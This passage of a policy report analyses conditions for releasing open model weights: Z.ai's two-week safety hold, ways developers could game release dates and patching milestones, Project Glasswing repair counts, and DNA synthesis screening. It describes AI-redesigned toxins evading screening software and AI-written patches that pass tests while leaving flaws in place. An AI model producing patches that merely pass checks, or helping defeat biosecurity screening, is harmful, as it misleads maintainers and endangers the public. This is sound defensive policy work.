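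By October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He noted that he is not a security expert and should have explained what he meant by "fine", which he now doubted was the right word for a costly change in how the industry works with software. He still distinguished between technology companies working hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing, and thought the evidence pointed to the former. The Firefox attack supported part of his argument, because an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

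Even with the qualifications, Lambert's argument doesn't account for the almost five months defenders had between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws using Mythos Preview. If they repaired the worst of these before September, a quiet September would show that early access worked, but would be little evidence about an open release in April. It would support Lambert if many of the repairs had not reached users by then. Nobody has published enough about the repairs to settle this.

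The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Z.ai's two-week delay. Kimi K3 had been available to download since July, so some attackers already had a substitute, though it was weaker at building exploits. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened if Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on August 14. To estimate the delay's effect, they would need to know which flaws defenders repaired during those 14 days and whether attackers with the weights would have exploited them sooner. Even a complete list of repairs would not answer the second question.

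### Safety delays and ordinary launch gaps

Developers often host a model for some days before they post its weights, even when they have no particular safety concern. They may need time to prepare files and documentation, or want to earn money from the hosted version while nobody else can offer it. The table compares Z.ai's hold with other recent releases.

| Model | Start of the interval | Weights public | Interval | Reason for the wait |
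|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI postpones the release, July 2025 | August 2025 | Some weeks; no date set | Safety concerns |
| GLM-5.2 | Hosted by June 14, 2026 | June 16 | At least 2 days | Probably logistics |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted on July 16, 2026 | July 27 | 11 days | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosted on August 14, 2026 | August 28 | 14 days | Safety evaluation and hardening |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Official launch in late August 2026 | At launch | None, but an anonymous public test came first | No announced wait |
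| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hosted on October 23, 2026 | November 4, as promised | 12 days | Unclear |

OpenAI said it delayed gpt-oss for safety, but defenders could not use the model in the meantime. GLM-5.2's delay looks like an ordinary launch gap. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) found that on June 14 subscribers could use the model, but the official blog page returned an error and there was no model card.

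Moonshot's two waits are harder to classify. It made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before launch, but that does not explain why it then waited 12 days. Z.ai's safety hold was only two or three days longer than Moonshot's waits. Either Moonshot was also doing safety work, or a launch gap of about two weeks is common among Chinese developers.

This affects how much credit the hold deserves. In the estimate above, 3% of systems would have been patched at release after a two-day gap like GLM-5.2's and 16% after an 11-day gap like K3's, compared with 20% after Z.ai's 14 days. If Z.ai would otherwise have released GLM-5.3 as quickly as GLM-5.2, the hold protected an extra 17% of systems. If it would have waited 11 days anyway, the hold protected an extra 4%.

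The software company MindStudio describes a circulating commercial explanation for Z.ai's gap, that it let Z.ai charge for access while demand was highest. Both explanations can be true. Z.ai still published a reason and kept to its date, so outsiders have a record to compare with its next release.

### Ways to game a date

There is no public evidence that Z.ai tried to game its date. But the release shows several ways a less scrupulous developer could keep a promised date and still give defenders very little benefit.

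A developer can choose a starting event that uses up most of the delay before defenders know about it. For example, Z.ai let the public test GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, under the name Ox Alpha before revealing what it was, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). If a developer counted a six-month delay from the start of such a test, maintainers could lose weeks before learning that the delay had begun. To expose this, the developer would need to publish a dated record of when each group received access, and a few of the listed defenders should confirm their dates. The record should also state which version each group received, because access to an older model gives less warning.

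Announcing a model early has a similar effect. A company can present its model on the first day of a 14-day delay and open the service on the tenth, leaving defenders four days. Z.ai's case was much milder because subscribers had access at once, but 杨's article says the programming interface would follow "soon". Maintainers whose tools needed that interface had to wait, though noze described it as available by August 18. The time to record is when an ordinary customer could first get an answer from the model in the form defenders need. Independent testers' logs can confirm it, and a dated copy of the service's documentation helps.

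The developer could also let the waiting period pass without starting new tests or sending any reports, then announce that it has completed a thorough evaluation. The best protection is a plan, published on the first day, that names the tests, the people who will run them and the flaws the developer will report to maintainers. Afterwards, the developer should publish the results, including the tests it didn't finish. For Z.ai, that would mean publishing the model's hacking scores before and after hardening, and the number of patches released in the two weeks. A partner's signed report would be stronger evidence than the company's own summary, provided the partner was free to publish criticism.

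Releasing a smaller version of a model can make a delay on the main model less meaningful. TechNode reported the release of GLM-5.3-Flash and its weights on August 27, a day before Z.ai published the larger GLM-5.3. According to noze's follow-up, Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3 by September 2. Flash has about 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, so more people can run it. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn took Flash's release to mean that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone.

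Whether Flash undermined the hold depends on how well it can hack, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 doesn't include Flash's scores. If Flash is much weaker, releasing it first was reasonable, as when OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model. If it is nearly as good, Z.ai effectively shortened its own delay. A developer should list every related model it plans to publish during the wait and give each one's scores on the tests that justified holding back the main model. A rule could also apply the hold to any related model above a stated score, so that developers can't avoid it by using a new name.

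The simplest way to game a fixed delay is to keep the planned schedule and relabel the ordinary gap before the weights' release as a safety delay. Outsiders can first compare the gap with the developer's earlier release intervals, and by that measure Z.ai's 14 days look like a real change from GLM-5.2. Stronger evidence would be an internal release plan from before the company discovered the risk, with a later document showing which date moved and why. A certifier could inspect both without publishing them. If the original plan already scheduled the weights for August 28, the safety evaluation might still have been useful, but it would not have delayed the release.

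## Writing a milestone for patched software

Z.ai's register of more than 2,400 flaws did not show how many had been repaired. A developer's promise to publish its weights once "the vulnerabilities are patched" is similarly unclear, because "patched" can mean either that a programmer has written a fix or that the fix is running on users' machines, which can happen half a year later.

### Five stages and five release dates

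Someone first has to find the flaw. Usually a model flags suspicious code and a person confirms the problem. The finder then reports it to the maintainer, who writes a fix and later ships it in a version that users can download. The last stage is installation. A company that runs its own software on its own servers can ship and install a fix on the same day, but a maintainer whose code runs inside other people's products can't control when they install it.

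Suppose a model finds a serious flaw on 1 March, and checking and reporting it takes ten days. The maintainer then takes 9 days to write the fix and 37 more to ship it, the averages for the browser projects that Schoen studied. Systems take an average of 63 days to install it, as in the estimate for Z.ai. The table shows when the developer could publish the weights under each reading of its promise.

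| The developer waits until | Release date |
|---|---|
| The model has found the flaw | 1 March |
| The maintainer has a report | 11 March |
| The maintainer has written a fix | 20 March |
| Users can download the fix | 26 April |
| 90% of systems have installed the fix | 18 September |

A milestone normally covers a list of flaws, so requiring every fix means waiting for the slowest one. If maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a flaw, with the same exponential spread as the installation times, they will have fixed 90 out of 100 flaws after about 32 days and all 100 after about 73 days. The last ten fixes therefore more than double this part of the wait, and a single abandoned project could keep the milestone from ever being met.

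### What Project Glasswing repaired

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has left a detailed public record of these stages. It began on April 7, 2026, and initially gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The project later expanded to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, *Project Glasswing*). In October, Anthropic merged the project with its program for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

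Mozilla's repair of 271 Firefox flaws is the clearest success. Weeks earlier, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, had reported 22 flaws from two weeks of work with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla maintains Firefox, so it could write and ship the fixes itself. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

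Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent reports to their maintainers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, according to a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

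The patched share thus rose from 6% to 12%, but this understates progress because many of the reports were new. A fairer measure counts only the flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November 2, more than five months later. The real share could be higher if many of the early reports were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed, or if maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it. Still, a milestone requiring fixes for 90% of the May flaws would very probably not have been met by November.

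A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck gave a lower count. Its researcher, Patrick Garrity, went through the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and had 5,276 left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had not yet reported 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between September 8 and November 2, the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

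The counts of 217 and 629 describe the same program on the same day. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that 629 flaws had a published fix but only 217 of those had the status "fixed" in the ledger. About 412 of the flaws that Garrity counted as reported but not fixed therefore seem to have had a fix already. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the reported flaws. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

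Even the figure of 629 is ambiguous. The dashboard says maintainers have "created and released fixes" for these flaws, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the same label to mean that a patch "has landed". Programmers usually say a patch has landed when it enters the source code, which in Schoen's browser projects happened weeks before users could download it. Anthropic states clearly that the figure does not guarantee wide installation, and none of its published counts measures installation.

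Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. In May, it had given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still recent, it was probably missing fixes that maintainers made without a public notice, and its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. The first reason no longer applies to the May reports, whose 90-day deadlines passed in August. The third seems more persistent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and in November Anthropic still said human checking was the step that limited its pace. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws.

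In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers unchecked reports through a service called OSS Scanner. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, which accounts for 34 of them, curl judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor, and had not yet decided on the other 9. This does not contradict Anthropic's published accuracy of 94.2%, which covers only findings that an outside firm has checked. But a developer that wants a high number of reports can get it by sending unchecked ones, which leaves maintainers less time to write fixes.

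In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic because it would not release details. Anthropic can't publish unfixed flaws without helping attackers, but a release rule can require counts of flaws at each stage, broken down by the month they were reported.

### How long the last systems take

With exponential installation times, as in the estimate for Z.ai, the number of days t that a shipped fix needs to reach a share c of systems is

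t = 63 × ln(1/(1 − c))

Reaching 90% takes 63 × 2.30, or about 145 days, and reaching 95% takes 63 × 3.00, or about 189 days. The last few percent take so long because each day's installations come from a shrinking group of unpatched systems.

Landolt and colleagues use a linear model that reaches full coverage after 63 days, which treats the average time to get the fix as the time by which every system has it. In that model, the average system would get the fix after 31.5 days. A linear rise with an average of 63 days would take 126 days to reach full coverage.

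The exponential model may itself be too optimistic, because it gives every system the same chance of updating each day. Suppose half of the systems update automatically after an average of 10 days, and the owners of the other half take an average of 116 days to update theirs. The overall average is still 63 days.

| Systems protected | Linear, complete on day 63 | Exponential, 63-day average | Half fast, half slow, 63-day average |
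|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 days | 44 days | 19 days |
| 90% | 57 days | 145 days | 187 days |
| 95% | 60 days | 189 days | 267 days |
| 99% | 62 days | 290 days | 454 days |

The mixed case looks best at first and worst later. A developer that extrapolated from the first three weeks would badly underestimate the wait, and the slow half might well include the hospitals and water utilities that most need protection. An average that covers only finished repairs can also be too low, because it leaves out systems that nobody has updated. Infosecurity Magazine reported in an October headline that Moody's had found a typical patching time of three months for flaws that attackers were exploiting. With an average of 91 days, 90% coverage would take about 210 days.

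These times are close to the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking. In the example with a flaw found on 1 March, the fix ships on day 56. If a rival published a comparable open model after four months, about 65% of systems would have the fix by then, and if it took seven months, about 92% would. A 90% milestone could therefore still be useful if the rival were slow, but a 95% milestone would take about 245 days, or eight months, and would probably come too late.

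A developer in this position could lower the threshold, but speeding up installation might be better. To reach 90% within four months of finding the flaw, systems would have to install the fix in 29 days on average, instead of 63. Automatic updates could achieve that for browsers and phones. Machines that must keep running need people who can test an update first. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports around the world, as a reason administrators can't install every update immediately.

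Someone also has to count the patched installations. Software makers can often see which versions their users run, and researchers can scan servers that face the internet. Neither method works well for equipment inside a hospital's private network, so the developer would need reports from a sample of operators. Download counts are weak evidence because one download may serve thousands of machines or none. Version numbers can also be misleading because some distributors add a fix to an old version without changing its main number.

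### One flaw or a whole class

A developer could meet a milestone for fixing a list of flaws while similar flaws remained in the same programs. After Mozilla had dealt with the Firefox flaws from the Opus 4.6 search, for example, a better model helped it find 271 more. In Epoch AI's October test of GLM-5.3, getting past the browser's protections still took only one further unpublished flaw. A rule that required fixes only for known flaws could have counted Firefox as ready both times.

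Many of these flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not, for example by putting a long piece of text into a space meant for a short one. Attackers can sometimes use these errors to run their own code. Anthropic's November list of published CVE records, the standard public entries for security flaws, has twelve entries each for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. Ten of the FreeRDP entries and all of the LibreOffice entries are memory errors. Fixing these flaws is worthwhile, but the pattern suggests that more remain.

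To deal with the whole class of errors, maintainers can rewrite the most exposed code in a language that prevents them, or isolate it so that an error does less damage. This may take years for a large program. A milestone could require it for a few components, such as those that open files from strangers, and measure the share of their code that maintainers have rewritten or isolated.

Where a rewrite is impractical, testers can estimate how many flaws are left by running two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 40 memory errors and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the errors in the program, there are about 100. The two searches found 58 of them, which leaves about 42 unknown. The searches should use different models and methods, because similar searches tend to find the same easy errors, which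 increases the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining errors too low.

### Racing attackers to a fix

A milestone that excluded seemingly harmless flaws would have missed the bugs behind the PHP emergency of October 2026. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them then. In 2026, the security team Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the issue.

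The fixes shipped on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first observed exploitation attempts to October 17 and reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

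Attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, but that can't explain the attempts on October 17. The later surge may have come partly from attackers studying the fix, but demonstration code and heavy publicity appeared at about the same time. Epoch AI's Firefox test is stronger evidence about this risk.

The damage in the PHP case is disputed. Ferreira's headline described the attack as ravaging servers, while Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the industry had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, reports mass patching worldwide, which may have prevented the worst damage. Five days after the fixes, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported another flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

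The main lesson for a release rule is that waiting until a fix is installed, rather than shipped, gives it time to reach most systems before the model becomes available to everyone. A developer that had tied its weights to "fix shipped" could have published them on October 21, when many operators did not yet know whether they were exposed. Attackers would have received the fix and a model able to study it on the same day.

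No rule can close this gap completely, because maintainers keep releasing fixes, and each one starts a new race between attackers and the users who need to install it. But a developer can measure how quickly users installed recent fixes. In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers stop relying on released patches once a patch reaches all users in about two weeks.

### How a developer could meet the wording and miss the point

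The easiest way to game a patching milestone is to count reports as fixes. Based on its November figures, Glasswing could have truthfully announced that maintainers had received 5,087 reports, or that they had responded to 71% of them, even though at most about 12% of the flaws had a known fix. The rule should specify the required stage and give no partial credit for earlier ones.

Patches vary in quality. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models write patches for six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests while leaving the underlying mistake in place. The researchers, who work at the security company 1Password, chose hard cases, so the result does not give a failure rate for ordinary patches. It is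 still a good reason to have someone attack each patch before counting it toward the milestone.

Unsupported devices also complicate the measurement of patch coverage. Suppose a million devices contain a flaw, but 200,000 of them no longer receive updates from their makers. If owners of 720,000 devices install the fix, coverage is 90% of supported devices and 72% of all devices. A developer that reports only the first figure overstates the public's safety. But if the rule counts every device, patching alone can't raise coverage above 80%. The developer can solve this by counting an unsupported device as protected once its owner has replaced it, disconnected it, or put it behind a tested barrier.

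Choosing easy projects can also inflate the results. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That is sensible for a service that sends more reports, but those projects would be a misleading sample for a milestone. Pooling all systems into a single percentage can mislead as well. If 98 million self-updating browsers have a fix and 2 million industrial controllers do not, the pooled coverage is 98%. Someone other than the developer should choose the programs before the scan starts, and the threshold should apply to each program separately.

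A developer can also reach its target by shortening the list of flaws. If it has fixed 700 of 1,000 flaws, removing 222 unfixed ones raises coverage from 70% to 90%. Some removals are legitimate, as when Anthropic's November update lowered three of its totals because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. Severity ratings leave more room for abuse. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the milestone covers only serious flaws, using maintainers' ratings instead of Claude's could nearly halve the list.

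Before Anthropic reveals the description of a finding in its ledger, it publishes a hash of the text, a kind of checksum that lets outsiders later confirm that nobody has altered it. The hash does not prove that the developer listed every flaw it found, so the certifier still needs access to the scan records. VulnCheck found ledger entries where the patch seemed to come before Anthropic's report. Such a patch protects users just as well, but a developer should not add already-fixed flaws to its list to raise the percentage.

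### A model clause

The clause below continues the example of a developer whose model found flaws in fifty widely used programs. The thresholds of 95% for fixes and 90% for installation are judgments, since no study has shown how much coverage makes a release safe. They allow for an abandoned project and are close to what is achievable before comparable open models appear. The condition on recent fixes is lenient given how fast attackers move. If systems take an average of 63 days to get a fix, 38% have it after 30 days, and the clause requires half.

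> The developer will publish the model's weights when the certifier named in this policy confirms in writing that all these conditions hold:
>
> 1. An outside body chose the fifty programs before the first scan, based on how many systems use them and how much harm their failure could cause.
> 2. The list includes every unfixed flaw that the model found in those programs by the closing date and that an outside reviewer or the maintainer rated high or critical. The developer published a hash of each entry on that date.
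> 3. Maintainers have shipped fixes for at least 95% of the listed flaws in versions that users can download. Independent testers have tried to defeat each fix and failed. Reports, replies and draft fixes do not count.
> 4. For each program, at least 90% of the systems in use run a version with every available fix for its listed flaws, or have a tested barrier that blocks attacks on those flaws. Unsupported systems count toward the total. The developer publishes coverage with and without unsupported systems, and explains how it measured both.
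> 5. For each listed flaw without a fix, the certifier has published why release is tolerable, without details that would help an attacker.
> 6. For each program, at least half of the systems installed the critical fixes of the past six months within 30 days of their release.
> 7. After the fixes shipped, two independent teams searched the programs' most exposed code for memory-safety errors, using the model without its refusals. Their estimate of how many serious errors remain undiscovered is below the limit that the developer set for each program before the first scan.
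> 8. The developer has removed an entry from the list only when the certifier agreed that it was a duplicate or not a flaw, and has published the number of removals and the reasons. A maintainer's decision not to fix a flaw does not remove it.

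## Writing a milestone for DNA synthesis screening

To address the risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen, several proposals, including Toner's, focus on the companies that make DNA to order and the checks they run before shipping it. Patching servers does not reduce this risk.

### What suppliers check

A biologist can order a piece of DNA by entering its sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. Synthesis screening takes place between the order and the shipment. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes its two parts. The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

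Recent American, British, international and industry standards largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, suppliers should also verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that suppliers should refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, and that governments should investigate who is behind them.

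DNA synthesis screening is a natural milestone for an open-weight model with biological abilities, because a downloaded model can't make DNA even with its safeguards removed. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early report from a project led by Microsoft, calls synthesis a choke point because digital designs become physical there. The screening software runs on the supplier's computers, where an attacker can't switch it off. It also checks an order the same way whichever model helped write it, so better screening reduces the risk from models that are already public.

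The drawback is that the developer depends on DNA companies that may not want to pay for screening. The disclosure model from cryptography has a similar drawback.

### A repair made before publication

The closest precedent for such a milestone began in October 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign a known toxin and submitted the new sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers brought a paper on this to a workshop, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

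They withheld the details and worked with suppliers and the makers of screening software. In a much larger computer test, thousands of redesigned proteins got past the software because it recognized dangerous proteins by their resemblance to known ones. The team developed and deployed an update before publishing the work in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that computer models rated most likely to work.

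That figure depends on predictions, since nobody made the toxins to see whether they worked. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites that study's results as evidence that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

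*The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, dates the first technical report to October 27, 2023. *Science* published the study on October 2, 2025, about 23 months later. Those months include writing and peer review, so the repair took less time. Still, a developer planning a six-month closed deployment should not assume that toolmakers can find a weakness, fix it and test the fix within that time.

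The precedent was also an easier case than an open-weight release in two ways. First, the design tools were already in wide use, so the researchers delayed only the description of the weakness. Anyone who discovered it independently could have exploited it in the meantime. Second, the repair needed cooperation from a few toolmakers, some of whose staff were co-authors, and nobody had to persuade suppliers that do no screening to start.

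The study's handling of sensitive data would suit a milestone well. The researchers withheld the most hazardous material from the public files and set up tiered access through IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva that reviews requests. A developer could likewise let qualified outsiders check its test of the screening software without publishing the test sequences.

In July 2026, Wittmann and several of the same co-authors reported a harder test of the four updated tools. Two did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of software, which checks what a sequence resembles, to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does is not ready for use. A screening result is therefore evidence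 about the design tools available when the test was run, and a developer should repeat the test with its own model shortly before release.

### Where the rules stand

A developer could avoid some of this measurement by waiting for a government to require screening, but the American experience suggests that this could take a long time.

Screening in the US began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to software that private companies developed in the mid-2000s and to government guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the White House made it a condition of federal research funding that laboratories buy DNA from suppliers that met baseline standards. The requirements were to start on April 26, 2025, and become stricter on October 13, 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of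 nucleic acid constructs*.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, by August 3. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department, said only that an update would follow. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 549 days after the order, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes was 15 months late.

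*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not be in full force until October 2027. Suppose a developer had promised in May 2025 to publish a model's weights once the revised framework was in force. It might have expected to wait until the end of that year. Instead, it would still be waiting now and could release the weights no earlier than 29 months after the promise. This is only one case, and the change of administration had disrupted the earlier framework. But a developer that ties a release to a government rule should also state what protection it expects from the rule, so that it can accept other evidence of that protection if the rule is late.

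The new policy is stronger than the old one. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST, the US standards agency, will verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI, a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

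However, the policy covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no such funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. NIST's work also depends on available funding, which the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* was uncertain.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the American market. In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the bills, pass the result early in its next term, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would not be ready until about early 2028, and suppliers might then need time to comply.

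The position elsewhere comes mainly from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

| Market | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, buyers with federal life sciences funding | Buy only from approved suppliers | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| US, other buyers | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress |
| UK | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Published, but voluntary |
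| EU | Proposed Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled |
| China | No national screening rule | Some large suppliers, including BGI, say they screen under an industry standard |

American buyers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins argue that domestic rules could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep American customers. The current policy will probably achieve less, since a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to follow it.

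### Four things a milestone could measure

A developer that promises to wait until "DNA screening is in place" could mean any of four things. Screening that is strong in one sense can still leave the public exposed in another.

The detection rate is the share of dangerous sequences that the software flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, because software that flagged every order would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. At a supplier with a million harmless orders a year, a false alarm rate of 1% would leave staff with 10,000 false alarms to review.

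Wittmann and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one score, Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP is the number of dangerous sequences flagged, FN the number missed, FP the number of harmless sequences flagged and TN the number passed, the score is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. The score is useful for comparing tools but would be a poor milestone. Suppose two tools each examine 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences. One misses 30 dangerous sequences and raises no false alarms, while the other catches every dangerous sequence but flags 30 harmless ones. Both score 0.73, although only the first would let a dangerous order through. A release rule should therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

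Supplier coverage is the share of the market that screens. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10%, have publicly identifiable screening. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because most major suppliers screen while smaller ones are inconsistent, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. A developer could therefore report very different figures depending on whether it counted companies or orders.

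Coverage should also depend on tests of what suppliers do. Zakaria and colleagues cite an exercise in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory sent 38 suppliers orders that should have raised concern. Nearly all of the suppliers shipped the material, including most members of the industry's screening consortium. Membership in a consortium, or a signed statement, is therefore weak evidence that a supplier would stop a dangerous order.

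Customer checks determine what happens after the software flags an order. They are hard to do well. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that a malicious buyer may work at a legitimate institution or pose as a qualified researcher, and Zakaria and colleagues add that the criteria for a legitimate customer are often open to interpretation. A certifier can measure how well these checks work by placing test orders for harmless material under invented identities, with the authorities' permission. Counting the suppliers with a written policy would be easier but much less informative.

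Benchtop machines make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. Under the new American policy, a machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But in 王's article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. Manufacturers can also check who is buying a machine. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* study, describes this check as one of several layers of control.

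The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to make progress on most of these measures by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that by then they want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They consider securing benchtop machines essential to this plan but know of nobody working on it full-time.

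### What a 97% detection rate is worth

Suppose that screening software catches 97% of dangerous orders and that the suppliers using it handle 80% of all orders. If dangerous orders are spread across suppliers in the same way as ordinary ones, the software flags

0.97 × 0.80 = 0.776

or about 78% of them. The other 22% get through, mostly because they go to suppliers that don't screen. The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

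| Situation | Dangerous orders flagged |
|---|---|
| 97% detection, 80% of orders covered | 78% |
| Detection improves to 99.9% | 80% |
| Coverage improves to 95%, with detection at 97% | 92% |
| 80% covered, but half of dangerous buyers seek out suppliers that don't screen | 39% |
| 80% covered, and all dangerous buyers do so | 0% |

In this example, near-perfect software adds only 2 percentage points, while wider coverage adds 14. So after a successful software update, a developer would do better to help more suppliers screen than to keep improving the software. It could pay small suppliers' screening costs or fund staff to review flagged orders. IBBIS already offers a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, designed partly for suppliers without their own biosecurity experts. But suppliers that don't screen can charge less and deliver faster, so some may refuse even free software.

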